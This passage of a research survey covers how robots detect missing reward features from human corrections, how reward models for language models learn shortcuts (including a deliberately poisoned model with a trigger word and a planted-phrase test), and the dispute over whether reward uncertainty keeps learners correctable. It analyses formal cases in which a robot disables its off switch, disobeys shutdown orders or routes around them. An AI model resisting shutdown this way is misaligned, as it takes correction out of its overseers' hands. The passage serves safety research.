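The last two rows show that the method can leave the robot too confident or not confident enough. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed away from the laptop, so the robot became confident of the wrong explanation. In the last case, the robot had the right feature, but people did not move the cup as its model predicted. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration lowers the cup to table height immediately and keeps it there. Most participants lowered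 it gradually, which seemed more natural to them.

### A faster method for pushes

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed. If she wants the cup lower, she will probably push roughly straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup ends up lower, she was probably trying to change something else.

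After bending its planned path towards the push, as the robot of Losey and colleagues does, the robot calculates the new path's features and searches for the smallest push that would have produced them. If u is the actual push, u* is the smallest one, and k is the number of dimensions of a push, the estimate is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where λ says how much the person dislikes effort. For example, with k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives β̂ = 3.5 if the smallest push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.5 if the smallest has a squared size of 3.

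These numbers have no fixed meaning, so the researchers calibrated them in a separate study. They asked 12 people to correct the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from their bodies, with one push in each run. They then calculated β̂ for each push with different sets of features, so that the robot sometimes had the feature being corrected and sometimes lacked it. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017), although some of these pushes were clumsy and also gave low values. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the features the robot had, so an ordinary learner would have drawn false conclusions from them.

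From these data, the robot can estimate the probability p that a new push is about one of its features. It also takes into account how the push changed those features. The new weights are

θ + αp [Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)]

where α sets the size of an ordinary update. If p is 1, the robot makes the usual update, and if p is 0.1, it makes a tenth of it. People often change several features by accident, so the robot estimates β separately for each one.

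### A trial with twelve participants

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on the arm with 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same trial. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant corrected the robot both when it used a fixed β and when it used the estimated β, without knowing how either method worked.

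The researchers showed participants the trajectory to teach the robot. This let the researchers measure what they call regret, the difference between the features of that trajectory and those of the one the robot followed. They also measured how much the robot's weights moved around during learning.

Estimating β gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and steadier weights (p = 0.0025) when the relevant feature was missing. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. In a questionnaire, participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

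Estimating β only prevents false learning. If the robot has no feature for tilt, estimating β stops it from changing the cup's height by mistake but does not teach it to hold the cup upright, so the person has to correct the tilt again next time.

The right response to a low β depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask what she means, while one that only receives occasional corrections could ignore those it cannot explain. The robot of Milli and colleagues instead obeys when it detects that a feature may be missing. The same evidence can therefore make a robot either less or more responsive to corrections, which matters for the dispute over whether an uncertain learner should defer.

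### How a rich hypothesis space hides the gap

When a learner's hypothesis space is rich, a missing feature can look like slight noise until the learner receives much more input. Bobu and colleagues add that the input also has to be varied.

Extending the bell-curve calculation gives a rough idea of how much input it takes. Suppose k features vary independently across the possible trajectories, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the person gives n demonstrations unrelated to any of them. The best-fitting weights then point in the direction of the demonstrations' average features, and the best-fitting β is about √(k/n).

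| Number of features | β after 1 demonstration | After 12 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

For comparison, if someone cares about a known feature and all their demonstrations are two standard deviations above average on it, β is about 2. With 100 features, 12 unrelated demonstrations would give a higher β. A robot that averages over all possible weights, instead of picking the best-fitting ones, would be less easily misled by a single demonstration, but it would also need more data to rule out the many candidates.

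The figures in the table fall only because the demonstrations vary independently of the known features. If the missing feature correlates with a known one, as in the cup example, β levels off above zero.

Milli and colleagues advise giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features make it more likely that the list includes the right one, and they make the robot more obedient early on. But they also weaken both tests for missing features, because both depend on the robot failing to explain what the person did. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

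### Teaching the robot a new feature

If a low β reliably signals that a feature is missing, the robot can ask for help with that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let the person teach it directly. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The feature's value should only decrease along this movement, which Bobu and colleagues call a feature trace.

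Every pair of states on a trace gives the robot a comparison, since the earlier state should have more of the feature than the later one. A trace of 39 states, the average in the tests on the real arm, provides 741 comparisons, though they are far from independent. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, with the feature's value in place of reward. The training also encourages all traces to start at similar values and to end at similar values. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain, which now changes that weight.

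In the first tests, someone who knew the algorithm taught six features on a real robot arm. Most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones, even in positions far from the traces. The hardest was a penalty for passing between two objects, for which the network learned only the general shape. The network also had trouble when it received both the positions and the orientations of the arm, because they were correlated in the traces. The researchers avoided this problem by giving it only the kind of input each feature needed, which requires knowing something about the missing feature in advance.

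The researchers also compared learning from traces and pushes with a neural network that learned the whole reward function from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature, the reward function learned from traces and pushes was closer to the true one at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while the network's error did not fall consistently with more demonstrations.

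Twelve people who had not worked on the method then taught three features, with ten traces for each. They used a simulator because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented a trial on the real arm. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though a study with only 12 participants could easily have missed a moderate difference. Reward functions built on these features were more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations, but the expert had supplied the pushes that set the weights.

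The participants had an easier job than someone correcting a robot at home, because the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and that something as abstract as comfort may be hard to demonstrate. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations, with the person teaching each feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them.

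A language model may be able to supply the missing feature instead. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model receives an instruction, any later additions to it, and a list of the features the robot can already compute. The model is prompted to propose one new feature if the list does not cover everything the person said, and otherwise to reply that none is needed. This saves her the work of giving traces, but she has to put the missing consideration into words or at least hint at it, and a push on the arm does not provide such a hint.

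### Features that the teaching neglected

A robot may have the right feature and still learn nothing useful about it, because the person paid no attention to it while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features by how much each one varies across the demonstrations. If someone carefully keeps a cup upright, its tilt will be similar in every demonstration. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, either the person does not care about the laptop or they were too busy with the tilt to think about it.

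The method decides how much variation is suspicious by simulating teachers who attend to a feature and teachers who ignore it, then comparing the variation in the two cases. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the remaining suspicious features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it gives most weight in the new ones to the features it asked about, and most weight in the old ones to the other features.

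In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. It generally learned a better reward function than a robot that asked about features at random.

The researchers also tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the task using its current reward function, so the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale based on the range of true reward in a set of test trajectories, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour.

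Most of this difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, demonstrations from people who had heard the feature's name also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly between them. However, the weighting is justified only if there is reason to believe that the person attended to the feature. Naming the feature provides that reason, and most participants said afterwards that they had emphasised the feature the robot named.

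The explanation always named the right feature, so the trial did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. The explanation also did not make teaching noticeably easier, as participants reported a similar workload in all three conditions. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred neither.

Merker and colleagues also tested their later method, which asks for comparisons instead of new demonstrations, with people. Correcting the robot's initial belief and telling people which features to focus on each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two worked better together than separately. Both methods still assume that the neglected feature is on the robot's list. If it isn't, the robot can't measure the feature's spread or tell the person to focus on it.

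### Simulated supervisors and real participants

In Milli and colleagues' simulation, the person follows exactly the choice model that the robot assumes, so the missing features must be why the robot does worse in the long run than if it had blindly obeyed. In a trial with volunteers, the volunteers' mistakes could also be a cause.

The trials can also reveal mistakes by human teachers that the simulations leave out. The participants who gradually lowered the cup caused a problem that the computer-generated demonstration did not, even though both had the same goal. In the trial by Merker and colleagues, people who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn, whereas the simulated teachers always knew which feature to demonstrate.

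However, the trials reveal little about how often people want something that a robot cannot represent, because the researchers chose the goals. They showed participants the desired path, described the feature to teach, or listed four objectives before each condition. They needed to set the goals to calculate an error, but this meant the participants knew what they were correcting. A person who is merely uneasy about how a robot moves may not know what they want to correct.

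A trial in which people pursued their own goals would need a different measure, such as how often they keep correcting the robot over several weeks. That measure would be hard to interpret, since people might stop either because the robot has learned what they want or because it keeps ignoring their corrections.

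## Measurements on reward models trained for language models

In the robot trials, researchers chose the goals, so they could check what the robot learned against them. People who compare a language model's answers use their own ideas of a good answer, which nobody can write down as a formula. Researchers therefore test reward models indirectly, by planting a correlation in the data or by changing one attribute of an answer and measuring how the score changes.

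### How a reward model learns to score text

Developers start with a trained language model, which turns a prompt x and an answer y into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A small added layer, the reward head, turns the embedding into a single score r(x, y). The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, y₁ and y₂, where a rater chose y₁. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

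ln(1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model with β fixed at 1. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

This procedure can produce a score that doesn't depend on what the rater valued. If the better answer is also longer in 90% of the pairs, a reward model that measures only length gets 90% of the held-back comparisons right. Researchers described this shortcut in 2023, along with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user. Early remedies dealt with one shortcut at a time. ODIN, from 2024, for example, gave length its own reward head so that developers could separate it from quality.

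The problem has persisted despite those remedies. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) found that a standard reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. But in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained with standard methods gave longer mathematical solutions lower scores, so a penalty on length would have made those models worse.

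### Two qualities that usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, compare preference data to a medical trial in which the prompt and its two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. A trial can separate the effects of two drugs only if some patients take one without the other. To separate the effects of the features that matter to raters, every combination of those features has to occur in the data. Some combinations are rare in practice, since few complete answers are short and few questions about work get informal replies.

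The effect was measured on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. The true reward was defined for the experiment as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and was used to label 15,000 pairs of answers for each training set. The reward model was trained only on the text and the labels. A pair is conflicting if one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

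| Correlation between the two gaps in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from a formula in the paper, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which assumes that the gaps follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Conflicting pairs are harder even without correlation, because the two gaps partly cancel, so the effect of the correlation is the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed.

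By the same formula, the training set in the bottom row still contains about 2,100 conflicting pairs. Unlimited data of this kind would separate the two qualities, but 15,000 pairs did not separate them well. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

### Raters who write their own prompts

HH-RLHF, a widely used data set from Anthropic, is confounded in a different way. In one part, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, and the data set counts the other answer as preferred. The data therefore never show which answer a rater who wants helpfulness would choose when the prompt asks for something harmful.

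Siththaranjan and colleagues filled this gap in 2024 by adding synthetic labels, so that every pair has one label for each aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extended data to control how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt:

ρ = P(prompt type matches the rater's aim)

At ρ = 1, the data have the same structure as the original HH-RLHF, and at ρ = 0.5 the prompt type does not predict the rater's aim. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim. The reward models received the rater's aim as an input but no label for the prompt type.

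All three reward models use the same fixed embeddings from the language model Llama-3-8B. The base model feeds the embedding and the aim into one network. The multihead model first converts the embedding into a shared representation, which cannot depend on the aim, and then has a separate reward head for each aim. The adversarial model adds a second network that predicts the aim from the shared representation, and training changes the representation to make this prediction fail. This is meant to remove traces of the prompt type, for which the aim is a stand-in.

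The table gives accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over five training runs.

| ρ | Base, matching | Multihead, matching | Adversarial, matching | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
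| 0.8 | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

As ρ rises from 0.5 to 1, the adversarial model's accuracy improves by 2.1 points on matching comparisons and falls by 10.2 points on mismatched ones. A developer with only the original data would see the improvement but could not measure the fall.

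At ρ = 1, even unlimited data cannot separate the effects. The reward model has to learn four rewards, one for each of two aims on each of two types of prompt. The training data cover only helpfulness on requests for assistance and harmlessness on provocations. The other two rewards never enter the loss, so any values for them fit equally well. The query matrix M is zero in those directions.

The adversarial method cannot make up for the lack of training examples that pair each aim with other types of prompt. When the aim and the prompt type always coincide, removing all information about one also removes all information about the other, including differences between prompts that matter to raters. Each reward head is still trained on only one type of prompt, so no training example can show whether its rule applies to other types.

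At ρ = 0.9, one comparison in ten breaks the pattern. Those 3,000 exceptions raise the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the base model. The adversarial model makes more use of exceptions, but it still needs some. It also relies on the assumption that the type of prompt can be removed without losing anything relevant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a case where this would be false, since the ideal length of an answer differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

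The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the reward models knew each rater's aim.

### Hidden context

Most preference data don't record what the rater was trying to achieve. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, Siththaranjan and colleagues call such an unrecorded influence "hidden context". They showed that a reward model averaging over it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

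Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the possible answers are full dosing details, a general explanation and a refusal. 60% of the raters want a useful answer and rank the three answers in that order. The other 40% put caution first and rank the general explanation highest, then the refusal, then the full details. Each rater answers without error.

| Comparison | Share who choose the first answer |
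|---|---|
| Full details or general explanation | 60% |
| Full details or refusal | 60% |
| General explanation or refusal | 100% |

With unlimited votes, equally divided among the three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores the general explanation at 1.55, the full details at 1.24 and the refusal at 0. No rater in either group ranks the responses in this order. A majority prefers the full details to the general explanation, but the model ranks the explanation first because it always beats the refusal. If the data contained no refusals, the model would rank the full details first.

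The general explanation may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the weighting of the two groups wasn't a deliberate choice, and the result depends on which answers happened to be among the options. More votes would only make the learner more confident in that result.

If raters write their own prompts, hidden context becomes a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors, who ask more specialised questions and like technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may favour jargon for any specialised question, including one from a patient. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between who the raters are and what they ask, but the model would still learn one average over people who want different things.

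They recommend asking raters for their reasons, as Hwang and colleagues did in simulation, and showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. To create such pairs, a person or machine must be able to make an answer longer or more formal without changing anything else.

### Penalising a list of shortcuts

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, deals with several shortcuts at once. Simple programs measure an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and the language model GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Training then changes the usual loss in two ways:

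loss = average of −ln σ(reward gap − λ₁K) + λ₂C

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and K measures how similar the two answers are on the listed attributes, from nearly 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical ones. A pair of similar answers therefore needs a wider reward gap to reach the same loss, which gives more influence to pairs that differ in substance rather than style. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each attribute within a training batch.

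The first change is probably the weaker one. The largest λ₁ that Ye and colleagues used was 0.1. At that value, when the reward gap is zero, a pair with K = 1 affects the reward only 5% more strongly than a pair with K = 0.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method and 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size. It scored 71.0% on RM-Bench, where the answers differ subtly in content and style, compared with 70.1% for the next best. The models compared on RM-Bench were trained on different data, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

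On RM-Bench's hard level, PRISM scored 46.9%, which is worse than guessing (50%) and below several models that it beat overall, one of which scored 53.0%. The weakest model in the comparison scored 34.5%, far enough below 50% to suggest that something in the answers consistently led it to score the wrong one higher.

The method makes up for what the data lack with the list of attributes and the assumption that the true reward is uncorrelated with all of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance. The assumption of zero correlation can be false even for a real shortcut. Suppose people care only about completeness, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length. If both have the same spread, a reward uncorrelated with length has to subtract half a point for length for every point it gives for completeness, so it would penalise length that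 a complete answer needs. The list also includes helpfulness and creativity, both rated by GPT-4o, and people may well want a reward model to value those.

In tests, PRISM's scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. This shows that the training penalty worked, but not that zero correlation was the right target.

### Dividing the embedding in two

Yang and colleagues wanted a method that needs no list. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits the embedding into a part they call causal and a part they call non-causal. The reward head receives only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the prediction fail. Another component is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from both parts, so neither can discard everything. A penalty called an information bottleneck limits how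 much information the causal part can retain.

"Causal" here means sufficient to predict the labels, which is weaker than the word suggests. If length predicts the raters' choices, the second head can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction then favours keeping it in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Only the bottleneck counters this, by discouraging information that adds little to the prediction. The method therefore makes up for the gap in the data by assuming that shortcuts are redundant once the reward model represents what people value. A shortcut that is easier to encode than quality could remain in the causal part.

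To test this, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the HH-RLHF training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, the chosen answer was the one with the phrase in about 94% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones had the phrase, so it no longer indicated which answer was better.

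| Reward model | Accuracy with ordinary data | Accuracy with the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

GoalRM, an earlier method, trains the embedding to distinguish preferred from rejected answers in terms of a goal. InfoRM uses an information bottleneck without splitting the embedding. InfoRM accounts for most of the improvement, reducing the loss of accuracy from 11.4 points to 4.0. CausalRM reduced it further to 1.7.

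The standard model's accuracy fell further than distraction by the phrase alone would explain. If the phrase appeared in each test answer independently, 42% of the pairs had it in only one answer. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone, and kept its normal accuracy on the rest, would still have scored about 62%. The standard model apparently also learned less about the content of the answers, though the network it started from, which had learned to write the phrase, may have contributed to the drop.

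The gains were smaller without a planted shortcut. On dialogue data from other sources, CausalRM's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 60.7% for GoalRM and 59.7% for the standard model. The planted test is better evidence that the method resists a shortcut, because the researchers knew the phrase was irrelevant. But the phrase was fixed, appeared at the start of an answer, and had exceptions in the training data. A tendency to agree with the user would be harder to separate from helpfulness.

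### Rewording the answers

Researchers at ETH Zürich looked for shortcuts in trained reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly and changes the wording until the ranking flips. In one version, GPT-4o rephrases the words the score is most sensitive to. In another, a program adds a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. A third version uses a reward model deliberately poisoned so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

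To find out what changes inside the network, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is unstable if the difference between its values for the two answers shifts a lot when the wording changes. In one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the 8B version), a classifier using the raw activity recognised paraphrased pairs from HH-RLHF 50.9% of the time, almost chance, compared with 94.6% using the autoencoder's features.

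The researchers then tried two repairs that leave the reward model unchanged. Steering suppresses the features that the rewording activates most, and residual correction learns an adjustment to the score from all the features. The table shows how many of the flipped HH-RLHF rankings each repair restored.

| Reward model | Paraphrase, steering | Paraphrase, correction | Added phrases, steering | Added phrases, correction |
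|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 29.5% | 20.5% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork, 4B | 44.0% | 33.3% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Beaver, 7B | 25.5% | 65.3% | 39.3% | 100% |
| Poisoned, 7B | 35.4% | 26.6% | 50.4% | 92.0% |

Correction works well against phrases added in a predictable way, but usually much less well against paraphrases. It also reversed a few rankings that had been right. After training on added phrases, the larger Skywork model got 3.9% of its previously correct rankings wrong. The paraphrases come from a search for failures, so the results do not measure how often ordinary differences in wording cause failures.

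The missing information comes from the assumption that rewording leaves a person's preference unchanged. In one published example, an answer that gently says alcohol "is something you use to calm down" is reworded to begin "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". A rater who cared about tone might well change her mind. A reward model can also score reworded answers consistently and still be wrong. One that scored only length could pass the test, because paraphrasing may leave an answer's length about the same.

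### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same data and lower the score when they disagree. Bakshi and Bose's robot planner opened the drawer more successfully with this penalty. Yang and colleagues list ensembles among the existing remedies for language models, citing 2023 work by Coste and colleagues, but neither they nor Ye and colleagues include an ensemble in their main comparisons.

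An ensemble of reward models can show some of what the data leave open, but how much depends on how widely its members' starting weights vary. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of quality and length, and the two responses in each training pair differ by as much in quality as in length. Gradient descent then changes only the sum of the two weights, and the difference between them stays at its initial value. If each member starts with random weights of standard deviation 1, this difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 across the ensemble, as it would for a Bayesian learner with that prior. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, that of the difference is 0.014, and the members agree closely although the data are just as ambiguous.

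Reward models that share a pre-trained network and differ only in their reward heads may all learn the same shortcut, because it is the easiest one to extract from their shared embedding.

Agreement among the members of an ensemble also doesn't show whether hidden context affected the votes. In the example of the two medicines, every member trained on enough votes arrives at the same three scores, so reward models can agree even when the raters disagree with each other. Conversely, members may disagree because they were trained on few examples of some unusual kind of answer, and more data of that kind would resolve the disagreement.

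Disagreement among the ensemble's members is therefore a useful reason to collect more comparisons or to avoid an answer. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, unless the designer has given them different starting networks, features or sources of data.

### Benchmark scores and the intended reward

Mathematics problems allow a partial check on these results, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Yang and colleagues trained a language model with each of their reward models and measured how many problems it solved. Before this training, it solved 66.9% of them.

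| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of solutions | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model, but the language model trained with it solved far fewer problems than before. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. The robot simulations showed the same gap between accuracy on held-back data and behaviour. In dialogue, InfoRM had been less affected by the planted phrase than the standard model was, but avoiding that shortcut did not prevent failure in another task.

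Yang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge open-ended dialogue. It rated answers from the CausalRM-trained model above those from the standard one in 54.8% of cases and below them in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. However, if the judge and the raters both favor a certain style, a reward model could win these comparisons by learning that style.

A benchmark is also a finite set of comparisons, so reward functions that agree on all of them can still differ on the answers a language model learns to write. Its labels, and those in the training data, may not reflect what people want. About 45% of the roughly 796,000 comparisons in PRISM's training mixture come from data sets whose preferences GPT-4 supplied.

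## The dispute over whether reward uncertainty keeps a learner open to correction

A learner with a wrong reward function does less harm if people can still stop or change it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Most goals give a system a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goal after someone switches it off.

Reward learning seems to offer a way to keep a learner open to correction. A learner that is unsure what the person wants can treat her order to stop as information about the reward function, which gives it a reason to obey. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots refused more orders as they learned, which suggests that this reason can weaken. The dispute over how long it lasts rests on arguments and small formal models.

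### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the hope that reward uncertainty keeps a learner open to correction. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it continue or switches it off. Both want the outcome that is best for her.

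The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

Δ = E[U × P(she allows the plan | U)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's expected gain from letting the person veto its plan, is never negative if she makes no mistakes, and is positive if the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. The same argument shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

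Suppose the plan is worth 2 if she likes it and −3 if she doesn't.

| Robot's belief that she likes the plan | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

If the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the robot waits only while the odds that she likes the plan are below 12 to 1. Above that, it expects her to stop a good plan by mistake too often. A learner that gains 0.462 nats per correction, as in the original cup example, needs five or six corrections on average to go from even odds to 12 to 1.

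For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the plan rises with U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the first term goes to zero, but the second term remains as long as she sometimes overrules the robot by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

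### What the result assumes

The robot has a reason to wait for the person only if her decision depends on U. It would have none if she pressed the switch at random. The basic game also lasts only one round, and there is no penalty for asking her.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online post, relaxes these assumptions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward function that only the person knows. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot has two possible plans. If the robot proposes the first plan and the person tells it to switch off, the robot learns that this plan is bad. But the second plan might be good for the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot stays on and proposes that one. The problem goes away if the person can also answer "wait", because the robot can then distinguish a rejected plan from an order to shut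 down.

A penalty for asking has a similar effect. In the table, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.03 by waiting, even if the person never errs, so it won't ask if the penalty is larger than that. The post points out that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. It also notes that the disobedient robots in its examples mostly pause or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the person has just rejected.

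In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the robot each see only part of the situation. According to Nayebi's (2025) summary of the result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because she learns something from the fact that it waits.

### A sign error in the reward function

The robot also needs the right set of possibilities to be uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies a robot that knows the formula for the reward except for one number, θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers the two equally likely. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth

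2 − 52θ

which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The person can order the safe option. If the robot starts on the risky plan anyway, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0.

The faulty robot values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, depending on θ, and in both cases prefers it to the safe option and to shutting down. By its formula, the person should never tell it to stop. When she does, the robot treats the order as a slip, which its model allows for in less than 1% of her choices. A slip is equally likely under both values of θ, so the robot learns nothing from it. It still considers both values equally likely, so it values the plan at 28 on average and carries on.

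In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so she would do better without the robot. The robot's uncertainty doesn't help her, because the robot wouldn't do better to stop under either value of θ.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to. She can now order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that gives her no chance to order a shutdown, it takes that route to avoid the risk of a mistaken order.

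Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. Carey (2018) gives figures for two such schemes in the conference version of the paper. If the reward for shutting down is 100, even a robot with the right formula shuts down. If the reward is exactly what the robot expected from continuing, trivial side effects determine whether it shuts down. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it lowers its reward by 0.01, but avoids shutdown if that raises its reward by 0.01.

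These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, since Carey chose both the error and the size of the loss. He mainly argues that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He recommends a small module that detects shutdown commands and overrides the learner. Its code should be simple enough for programmers to verify, and the learner should have no reason to disable it.

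Carey also finds a gap in the test of Milli and colleagues, in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether it could have predicted the orders. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when choosing for itself. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but does the wrong thing from then on, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

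### Fully updated deference

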